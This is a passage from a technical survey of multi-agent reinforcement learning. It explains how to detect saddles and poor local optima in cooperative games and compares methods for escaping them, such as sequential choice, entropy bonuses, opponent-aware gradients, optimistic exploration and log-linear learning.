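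The simplest way to look for an escape direction is to change all the policies slightly at random and resume training. If the run was at a saddle, the reward soon rises above its old level. Comparing rewards can also measure the curvature along a joint direction, but this takes many samples. At the saddle of the two-action game, raising both probabilities by 0.1 increases the average reward by 0.03. It takes about 10,000 rounds with each joint policy for this difference to reach three times its standard error.

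When agents still randomise, another test takes less computation because it needs no eigenvalues. Panageas and Piliouras use a condition called weak stability, which requires that if one randomising agent switches to any single action it currently uses, every other randomising agent remains indifferent among the actions it uses. They prove that in networks of coordination games, the replicator dynamic converges to an equilibrium that meets this condition from almost every starting point. The saddle fails the test because agent 1 strictly prefers a once agent 2 always plays a. Neither test detects a local optimum, and both can miss saddles with zero curvature, such as the one in the earlier game where three agents are rewarded for an even number of b's.

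**Two-agent deviations.** Letting two agents switch actions at once exposes the trap at $(0,0)$. With ten agents, five actions each and one state, a deterministic joint policy has 720 two-agent deviations, compared with 40 single-agent ones. With many states, one can train a single controller for both agents while keeping the others frozen. This check misses traps that only three or more agents can leave together. In the earlier example where ten robots all play a, the reward rises only if all ten change.

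**A known optimum or an upper bound.** A run fell short if any other joint policy, whether from another run or written by hand, earns more. An exact solver or a central controller that sees everything can provide an upper bound, and a run that reaches it has found a best joint policy. A gap below the bound may come from poor learning or from the agents lacking information that the controller has. Suppose the team earns 1 if agent 2 correctly names the result of a fair coin toss that only agent 1 has seen, and 0 otherwise. The controller always earns 1, but agents that cannot communicate average at most 1/2, so even their best joint policy falls 1/2 below the bound.

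### How good the endpoints are in practice

Tewolde and colleagues compared learning methods on 61 decision problems in which an agent forgets what it has seen. In some, the agent cannot tell tests in simulation from real use. In others, it searches a network for suitable candidates and must forget the unsuitable ones. The rest are random. The largest problem has about 23 million nodes in its decision tree. The researchers ran each method from 12 random starts per problem and reported the median. They used the best of four step sizes for projected gradient and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad, a gradient method with adaptive steps.

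They also tested regret matching, which needs no step size. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy, and it chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. A variant, regret matching+, resets negative totals to zero after every step.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which no other method found a higher value |
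|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching+ | 90% | 70% |
| Gurobi, an exact solver | 28% | 36% |

On problems where both methods converged, regret matching+ was usually less than ten times as fast as projected gradient. The differences of several orders of magnitude come from problems where projected gradient reached a limit on time or updates. On one search problem with about 86,000 nodes, regret matching+ converged in two minutes, while projected gradient never converged.

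Gurobi solved 17 of the 61 problems, none with more than 100,000 nodes. Outside the simulation family, it solved none with more than about 20,000. On the simulation and search problems that Gurobi solved, projected gradient also reached the optimum. Projected gradient did less well on the random problems. On one with about 12,000 nodes, its median run earned 0.97, while the optimum was 1. On another with about 24,000, both projected gradient and regret matching+ converged to 0.66, although Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.72 before it ran out of time. On large simulation problems, every learning method found a better policy than Gurobi did.

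These results are encouraging, but a median over 12 starts is not a success rate, and most of the problems have no known optimum. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems in which nearly every start fails. One is to maximise

$$f(x)=\frac{(x^k-\epsilon)^2}{\epsilon}\quad\text{for } 0\le x\le1.$$

Every start below $\epsilon^{1/k}$ leads to $x=0$, where $f=\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $k=100$, 95.5 per cent of starts end at a value of 0.01, although the best value is about 98. Finding the better optimum with 95 per cent probability takes 66 restarts. In another example, regret matching jumps past the best policy on its first step and gets stuck at the worst one, while projected gradient succeeds from nearby starts.

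Sakos and colleagues measured average rewards directly in two-agent games with 3 to 20 actions, where matching on different actions gives different rewards and a mismatch gives none. They generated 100 games of each size and ran training from 1,000 starting points in each game. Projected gradient averaged roughly 88 to 90 per cent of the best reward, and the replicator dynamic 82 to 86 per cent. The number of actions made little difference. These games are fairly forgiving because a mismatch carries no penalty.

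Theory for random games explains why average results can look good even when learners rarely find the best equilibrium. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) studies two agents with $K$ actions each who rank the $K^2$ outcomes in the same random order. The agents take turns switching to their best response. For large $K$, such a game has about $K/2$ deterministic equilibria, and agents starting at random reach the best one with probability about $e/K$, where $e\approx2.72$. For $K=100$ that is under 3 per cent. On average the agents reach about the 22nd best of 50 equilibria, which is hardly better than picking one at random.

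But all these equilibria are good outcomes. The worst ranks no lower than about $K\ln K$, which for $K=100$ is around 460th out of 10,000. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even the worst equilibrium earns about 0.95. With random payoffs, equilibria are good because each must be the best outcome in both its row and its column, which requires a high reward when there are many actions. In games such as the climbing game, where a few outcomes are much better than the rest and lie next to heavy penalties, an equilibrium need not be close to the best outcome.

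The theorem concerns best responses, and gradient learners may reach different equilibria from the same starting points. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) compares simultaneous best responses with gradient learning in simulated games with three or more agents whose payoffs nearly had a potential. Simultaneous best responses reached equilibria with comparable payoffs much faster. With two agents and many actions, however, they end in a cycle of length two. Best-response runs may therefore be a quick way to estimate typical rewards in larger teams, though similar average payoffs do not show that the two methods have the same basins of attraction.

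## Choosing a method that avoids poor local optima

When restarts are too expensive, a designer can instead change the class of policies, the objective or the update rule.

### Choosing actions in sequence

Ye and colleagues proved that multi-agent policy gradient can converge to a poor joint policy. They propose a two-stage method, Transformation And Distillation, in which the agents coordinate their choices during training and choose separately afterwards.

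In the first stage, the agents choose in a fixed order. Agent 1 sees the state, agent 2 sees the state and agent 1's action, and so on. The environment gives the reward and moves to its next state only after the last agent has chosen. One learner can treat this as a single-agent problem in which a state consists of the original state and the actions chosen so far. If each choice has the discount factor $\gamma^{1/n}$, a full round of $n$ choices has the original discount $\gamma$. This multiplies the value of every policy by the same constant, so the best policy does not change.

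In the second stage, each agent learns to reproduce its part of the resulting policy without seeing the others' actions. This is easy if all agents see the state and the policy is deterministic, because each agent can work out what the earlier agents will do. Ye and colleagues prove that if the single-agent algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy, the whole method finds an optimal joint policy in any common-payoff game where the agents observe the full state.

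In the two-action game, let agent 1 play a with probability $p$. Agent 2 plays a with probability $q_a$ after seeing a, and $q_b$ after seeing b. The expected reward is

$$J=2p\,q_a+(1-p)(1-q_b).$$

Agent 2 now has a separate probability for each of agent 1's actions, so it can learn to answer a with a while still answering b with b. Once $q_a$ exceeds 1/2, agent 1 gains by switching to a, and the agents leave (b,b).

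The trap can remain if training never covers agent 1 playing a. At $p=q_a=q_b=0$ the agents earn 1, and small changes in $p$ and $q_a$ only reduce the reward. The earlier example of the hallway and the room has the same problem. If some training runs start just after agent 1 has played a, agent 2 learns the right response and the trap disappears. Sequential choice therefore turns a coordination problem into an exploration problem, which single-agent theory can handle under its usual coverage conditions.

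With ten agents and five actions each, the transformed problem has about 2.4 million states for every original state, although the learner compares only five actions in each. Ye and colleagues use neural networks to avoid storing these states separately, but their optimality theorem then holds only if the network and its training algorithm still find the optimum.

Distillation can also lose coordination. Suppose (a,a) and (b,b) each give a reward of 2, mismatched actions give 0, and the learner tosses a coin to choose agent 1's action and has agent 2 match it, so the agents always receive 2. Ye and colleagues' distillation loss trains each agent's separate policy to match how often that agent takes each action on average. Both agents would then play a half the time, independently of each other, and receive only 1 on average. A designer can prevent this by making the coordinated policy deterministic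 before distilling it.

The theorem does not cover agents with private observations. During training, a later agent may learn something from an earlier agent's action that it could not learn during ordinary play. In the earlier game where agent 2 has to name the result of a coin toss that only agent 1 has seen, agent 1 could signal the result through its action. The coordinated policy would earn 1, but after distillation agent 2 would have to guess and earn 1/2.

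Ye and colleagues combine the method with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They compare it with MAPPO, which applies PPO to agents with separate action choices, and HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another. On six battle maps from the video game StarCraft, their method did better than MAPPO on four and HAPPO on five. On one map, it won nearly every battle, while MAPPO settled on a worse strategy.

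They also designed a map with a known poor local optimum. Three units face several enemies, including one that explodes unless all three shoot at it together. If all three are shooting at a nearer enemy, one unit that switches targets alone doesn't prevent the explosion and slows the attack. Their method escaped this local optimum after about 4 million steps, but MAPPO did not. Their method also did clearly better than MAPPO on the hardest of three football tasks.

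The separate policies performed about as well as the coordinated ones, so in these tasks the agents lost little by giving up information about one another's actions. But each result averages only three random seeds, and none of the StarCraft or football results shows that the agents reached the best possible policy.

### Adding a bonus for randomness

Sequential choice requires central training. Agents can add an entropy bonus using only their own policies. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and for action probabilities $x$ it equals $h(x)=-\sum_a x_a\ln x_a$. In the paper that supplied the two-action game, Zhang and colleagues maximise

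$$J_\iota(\theta)=J(\theta)+\iota\sum_i\sum_{s_i}\omega_i(s_i)\,h\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_i)\big),$$

where $\iota$ is the weight of the bonus. Each agent's state weights $\omega_i(s_i)$ are fixed in advance and add up to 1. They do not depend on how often the agent visits each state, so the agent can calculate the gradient of its bonus exactly. Fixed weights also keep the bonus concave in the action probabilities. If it is concave enough to outweigh the upward curvature of $J$, the whole objective has a single optimum.

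In the two-action game, the second derivatives of the new objective form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\dfrac{\iota}{p(1-p)}&3\\[2mm]3&-\dfrac{\iota}{q(1-q)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, the diagonal entries are at most $-4\iota$. The objective is concave everywhere if $4\iota\ge3$, or $\iota\ge0.75$. At the optimum, both agents use the same probability $p$, which satisfies $3p-1=\iota\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

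| Weight $\iota$ | Stationary points | $p=q$ at the best one | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.997 | 1.99 |
| 0.75 | 1, objective concave | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | 1, objective concave | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The poor optimum disappears at a weight of about 0.32, well below the weight at which the objective becomes concave. A weight of 1/3 therefore removes the poor optimum with almost no loss of reward, while a weight of 0.75 loses 17 per cent of the best reward.

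Zhang and colleagues' theorem holds for games with many states but needs a large weight. If $\bar L_J$ bounds the curvature of the average reward in the agents' action probabilities and $\omega_{\min}$ is the smallest state weight, the condition is $\iota\,\omega_{\min}>\bar L_J$. All action probabilities must also stay above some $\delta>0$ throughout learning. With fixed steps of size $\alpha$, the expected distance from the optimum of $J_\iota$ after $T$ updates then has a part that shrinks as

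$$\exp\!\big(-\delta^2(\iota\,\omega_{\min}-\bar L_J)\,\alpha T\big),$$

plus errors from sampling, from the critic and from each agent's limited view of the network. Unlike their theorem without the bonus, this bound applies to the last policy of the run.

Each condition has a drawback. A probability floor of 1 per cent makes $\delta^2$ equal to 0.0001, so the guaranteed rate is slow. The state weights add up to 1, so for an agent with 100 local states, $\iota$ must be at least 100 times the curvature bound. The proof also uses a conservative estimate of the entropy's curvature. In the two-action game, this estimate requires a weight above 1.5, and at that weight the agents earn about 0.98, which is less than the 1 they would earn at the poor optimum that the bonus removes.

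In general, the joint policy that maximizes $J_\iota$ has a reward of at least $J^*-\iota\sum_i\ln A_i$, where $J^*$ is the best reward without the bonus and $A_i$ is the number of actions of agent $i$. This bound is useful only for small $\iota$, but the theorem requires large $\iota$.

A large bonus can even make the worst policy maximize the objective. In the earlier process with positions L, M and R, the agent cannot see its position and earns the least when it pushes left half the time. With $\iota\ge8/9$ the objective is concave, and because left and right are interchangeable, this policy is its only maximum.

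### Lowering the bonus over time

The designer can recover the lost reward by training with a large bonus and then reducing it. In the two-action game with $\iota=0.75$, the agents reach $p=q=0.91$ from any start. This point lies in the basin of attraction of $(1,1)$, so they reach the best joint policy even if the designer then removes the bonus all at once.

This also works with exact gradients if the penalty for a mismatch is 30. The objective then becomes concave only at a weight of 15.75, where the agents play a with probability 0.68 and earn about $-12$ because they mismatch so often. But 0.68 is above the saddle at about 0.49, so without the bonus the agents move to (a,a).

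The climbing game shows that lowering the bonus can still lead to a poor optimum. With a very large bonus, both agents choose almost uniformly. As the bonus shrinks, they move through c to (b,b), just as they do without a bonus, and earn 7. The single optimum under a large bonus depends on which actions do well against a nearly random partner, and in this game those actions don't lead to the best joint policy.

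Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the bonus has a constant weight, so it does not establish how fast to lower the weight or where the agents will end up. A designer can try several schedules and compare the final policies on the original reward. Varying the starting policy too gives information about other basins of attraction, because a large bonus tends to bring all runs to the same point before its weight falls.

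### Anticipating how the others will learn

When the agents' rewards differ, an agent can also influence which equilibrium they reach by considering how its own behaviour will change what the others learn. For two agents with one parameter each, a one-step version adds a correction to agent 1's gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial p}+\lambda\,\frac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial p\,\partial q}\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial q}.$$

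The second derivative measures how changing $p$ affects agent 2's next update. The last factor measures how much agent 1 gains from that effect, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the correction.

In the earlier stag hunt, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 hunt stag. Agent 1's ordinary gradient is $3q-2$, and its correction is $3\lambda(2+3p)$, which always favours stag because agent 1 benefits when its partner hunts stag. With direct parameterisation, small steps and $\lambda=0.05$, the share of starting points that lead to both agents hunting stag rises from 22 per cent without the correction to 51 per cent with it.

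*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies a longer-range version called Meta-MAPG, which looks several updates ahead and accounts for both the agent's own learning and its peers' learning. In a stag hunt tested on a grid of 441 starting policies, Meta-MAPG increased the share that led to cooperation from 27.0 to 42.6 per cent.

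The increase in success comes from correcting for the peers' future learning. In 100 paired runs of the stag hunt, ordinary policy gradient succeeded 27 per cent of the time, as did a version that corrected only for the agent's own future learning. Correcting only for the peers' learning raised the success rate to 42 per cent, the same as the full method. Larger ordinary gradient steps did not reproduce this gain. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the success rate was 8 per cent without the peer correction, 32 per cent with it alone and 37 per cent with the full method.

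Shcherbinin and colleagues' theorem requires the correction to be aligned with the target equilibrium. Let $M$ be the correction and $D_M$ the matrix of its first derivatives at the target. The correction is aligned if $\tfrac12(D_M+D_M^{\top})$ has only negative eigenvalues, which means that changes in the correction near the target pull the agents towards it from every direction. Under this condition, the correction enlarges the region in which their proof guarantees convergence, though the agents converge to a point slightly shifted from the original equilibrium.

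In the experiment, they measured the angle between the correction at the first update and the direction of cooperation instead of calculating these eigenvalues. The average cosine was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect alignment. The correction turned failure into success at 72 grid points and never did the reverse. This supports their explanation for this game, but a designer would have to check the alignment again in any other game.

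Because the correction moves the equilibrium, the agents must eventually return to ordinary gradients. If they have entered the basin of the original equilibrium by then and stay there, the local convergence theorem for policy gradient applies again. Over 80 runs, 42.5 per cent succeeded with this switch and 41.25 per cent with a permanent correction, so the experiment showed no clear benefit from switching.

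The evidence from neural networks is weak. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with only the peer correction had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary training. But one of the 25 runs had a return of 117, which accounts for nearly all of that average, and the median was zero for every method. When the agents switched back to ordinary gradients at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs learned the task.

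This method helps less in common-payoff games. In the two-action game, agent 1's correction is $3\lambda(3p-1)$, which favours action a only if agent 1 already plays it more than a third of the time. For small $\lambda$, the boundary between the basins under direct parameterisation remains $p+q=2/3$. At $(0,0)$ the correction points further into the corner, which strengthens the trap. In the stag hunt, the method enlarges the better basin because each agent benefits from a change in its partner's policy that the ordinary gradient ignores.

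### Responding to simultaneous updates

Agents can also miscoordinate because each responds to the policies the others had before the current update. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let them respond to the updated policies instead. With $\theta_i^{(0)}=\theta_i$, each agent computes

$$\theta_i^{(k)}=\theta_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i\big(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}^{(k-1)}\big)$$

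for $k=1,\dots,K$ and adopts the last result. Every calculation starts from the agent's original parameters, so the final policy is one gradient step away from the old one, in a direction that takes the others' steps into account. As $K$ grows, the result converges if the step size is small enough.

In the two-action game with $\eta=0.1$, setting $K=2$ makes the joint displacement from the saddle grow by 39 per cent per update instead of 30. In the limit of large $K$, it grows by about 43 per cent. The boundary between the basins stays at $p+q=2/3$, so agents that start in the poor optimum's basin still converge to it, but faster. This agrees with Reddi and colleagues' theorem, which covers convergence to a local Nash equilibrium but not which one the agents reach when there are several.

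The method can still help agents learn complicated tasks. MAPPO with $K=2$ matched or beat every other method on nine of 11 StarCraft maps, with ten seeds per map. A version built on another algorithm was the only method to win more than 5 per cent of battles on two very hard maps. Most of the benefit came from $K=2$, and the computation for policy updates grows in proportion to $K$. These results show better learning in practice, but not that the agents avoided poor local optima.

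### Searching for the highest reward

Relative overgeneralisation, which leads agents away from (a,a) in the climbing game, also affects value-based methods. In these methods, each agent learns a score for each of its actions and usually takes the highest-scoring one. In QMIX, a network combines the agents' scores into an estimate of the team's reward, and raising any agent's score never lowers the estimate.

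In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) test QMIX on a game in which two agents each choose from three actions. They earn 8 if both play the first action, $-12$ if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Against a uniformly random partner, the first action averages $-5.3$ and each of the others averages $-4$. QMIX estimated the value of the best outcome at $-7.76$ instead of 8 and settled on an outcome worth 0.

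They add a second, optimistic estimate for each action, which rises towards higher rewards but does not fall after lower ones:

$$f\leftarrow f+\alpha\,\max(r-f,\,0).$$

When agents explored by favouring actions with high optimistic estimates, QMIX valued the best outcome at 7.8 and the agents could find it. In the climbing game, the highest reward from action a is 11, against 7 for b, so an optimistic agent would keep exploring a even though it usually leads to a penalty.

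The paper proves that the optimistic estimate converges to the highest reward available from each action, provided the other agents keep playing their parts of the best joint action with positive probability. The proof also assumes that the team's reward splits into one term per agent and that the largest possible value of each agent's term identifies its best action. The proof relies heavily on this assumption because the agents observe only the total reward. In practice, the paper trains networks whose outputs add up to an estimate of the total reward, and lets the estimates fall a little after low rewards to make training more robust.

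Optimism can mislead agents when rewards are random. Suppose (b,b) gives a reward of 10 in one round out of ten and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is 1, but the optimistic estimate rises towards 10, well above the 2 available from (a,a). If several outcomes are equally good, the agents may also explore different ones and fail to coordinate.

### Can a different loss make wrong solutions unstable?

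Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, remove QMIX's restriction on how the scores combine. The network can then represent every reward correctly, but the agents' individually highest scores may no longer point to the best joint action. They argue that learning avoids these wrong solutions if the agents mostly play the actions with their highest scores. Their loss in a one-state game is

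$$\mathcal L(\mathbf q)=\sum_a\mu(a\mid\mathbf q)\,\big(y(a)-Q(a;\mathbf q)\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf q$ contains the agents' scores, $y(a)$ is the true reward of joint action $a$, $Q$ is the network's estimate and $\mu$ is the probability of playing $a$. Since $\mu$ depends on the scores, changing a score alters both the estimate and how often each joint action contributes to the loss.

Hu and colleagues assume that the game has one best joint action, that each agent has a unique highest score, and that the agents nearly always play it. They also assume that the network's estimates respond to changes in the scores in enough directions. They state that, under these conditions, every wrong solution with zero loss is an unstable saddle and the correct solutions are stable.

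The theorem cannot be right for this loss. The loss is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it is never negative, and any point where it is zero is a global minimum. Such a point cannot be a saddle, because the loss does not fall in any direction from it. The policy $\mu$ changes with the scores, but all the errors it multiplies are zero at such a point.

The proof also assumes that if the agents are not playing the best joint action, one of them can raise the reward by switching to its part of that action. This is false at (b,b) in the two-action game. Even if the curvature argument worked, it would not rule out the coordination traps that matter most for policy gradient.

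The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. In two matrix games, the unrestricted network learned all the rewards and gave the best outcome the highest score, while QMIX missed that outcome. The method also did better than several alternatives on some difficult StarCraft and football tasks. But removing QMIX's restriction alone gave very poor results on one hard StarCraft map. Hu and colleagues obtained their good results after adding rewards for visiting unfamiliar states and changing how they calculate learning targets. Better exploration and a more flexible network are therefore more plausible explanations for the good results than the instability of wrong solutions.

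### Making rare mistakes on purpose

Log-linear learning uses randomness to move agents between equilibria. In each round, one randomly chosen agent revises its action while the others repeat theirs. If $r_i(a)$ is its reward when it plays $a$ against their current actions, it chooses $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{r_i(a')/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how often an agent makes mistakes. In a one-state potential game with potential $\Phi$, the agents spend a share of time at each joint action proportional to $e^{\Phi/\tau}$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, they spend nearly all their time at the joint action with the highest potential, which is the best joint action in a common-payoff game.

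At low temperatures the agents rarely leave the best outcome, but they also take a long time to find it:

| Temperature in the two-action game | Long-run share of time at (a,a) | Average revisions to reach (a,a) from (b,b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 44,000 |

If the penalty for a mismatch is 30, leaving (b,b) at a temperature of 0.2 takes more than $10^{67}$ revisions on average, so the long-run guarantee still holds but has no practical value.

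*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to games with several states and a fixed number of steps. A critic estimates the long-run value of every joint action, and the agents apply the rule separately in each state, using these values as rewards. At the last step the values are the immediate rewards, so the one-state theorem applies. Once play at that step settles, the values at the previous step settle too, and the argument continues backwards to the first step. In Markov potential games, the resulting long-run policy maximises the potential as mistakes become rare.

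This requires agents to observe one another's actions and learn a value for every joint action in every state, which is impractical for large teams. The paper gives no bound on how long learning takes.

Maximising the potential is also the wrong aim in some games. In the paper's two-stage stag hunt, log-linear learning selected hare, although hunting stag gave both agents a higher reward. Another rule selected stag. Its agents usually repeat their actions while content and choose at random while discontent, and higher rewards make them more likely to become content. The rule's long-run outcomes maximise total reward if every group of agents can be affected by agents outside it.

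Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, propose a method that does not require the game to have a potential. Each agent holds a belief about the others' policies and responds to it. An agent draws a new belief when observed play contradicts its current one. It also occasionally draws one without a contradiction, more often when its expected reward is low. In the long run, the agents spend most of their time at approximate equilibria where the least satisfied agent does as well as possible. If the agents share a reward and respond to it in the same way, these are the best approximate equilibria the method can represent.

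The search can be very long here too. If ten agents have five actions each and describe every other agent's policy in steps of 10 per cent, each agent has about $10^{27}$ possible beliefs.

### Matching the method to the problem

If the agents share a reward, all see the state, and can train together, then sequential choice has the strongest guarantee of reaching the best joint policy. For other problems, the table gives a reasonable first choice. The designer should compare the result with the best policy that ordinary restarts find using the same total computation.

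| Game | Information needed in training | Main cost | Method to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common payoff, all agents see the state | Actions of agents earlier in the order | Many more states, then distillation | Sequential choice |
| Common payoff, private observations | The same, plus each agent's observations | A possible loss of reward in distillation | Sequential choice, testing the separate policies |
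| Common payoff, nearly random play favours the best actions | Each agent's own policy and reward | Tests of several schedules | Entropy bonus that falls over time |
| Common payoff, best outcome next to heavy penalties, little randomness in rewards | Team reward and shared training | Extra value networks | Optimistic exploration |
| Different rewards, each agent gains if others move towards the target | Others' rewards and learning rules | Extra derivatives and many test runs | Peer correction, then ordinary gradients |
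| Few joint actions, small penalties for mistakes | Everyone's actions | Very long learning | Log-linear learning, if the highest potential is the aim |
| Simultaneous updates conflict, choice of equilibrium matters less | Everyone's updated policies | Policy updates take about $K$ times as long | K-level gradients with $K=2$ |
| Small game, each run is cheap | No additional information | Many complete runs | Restarts from varied policies |
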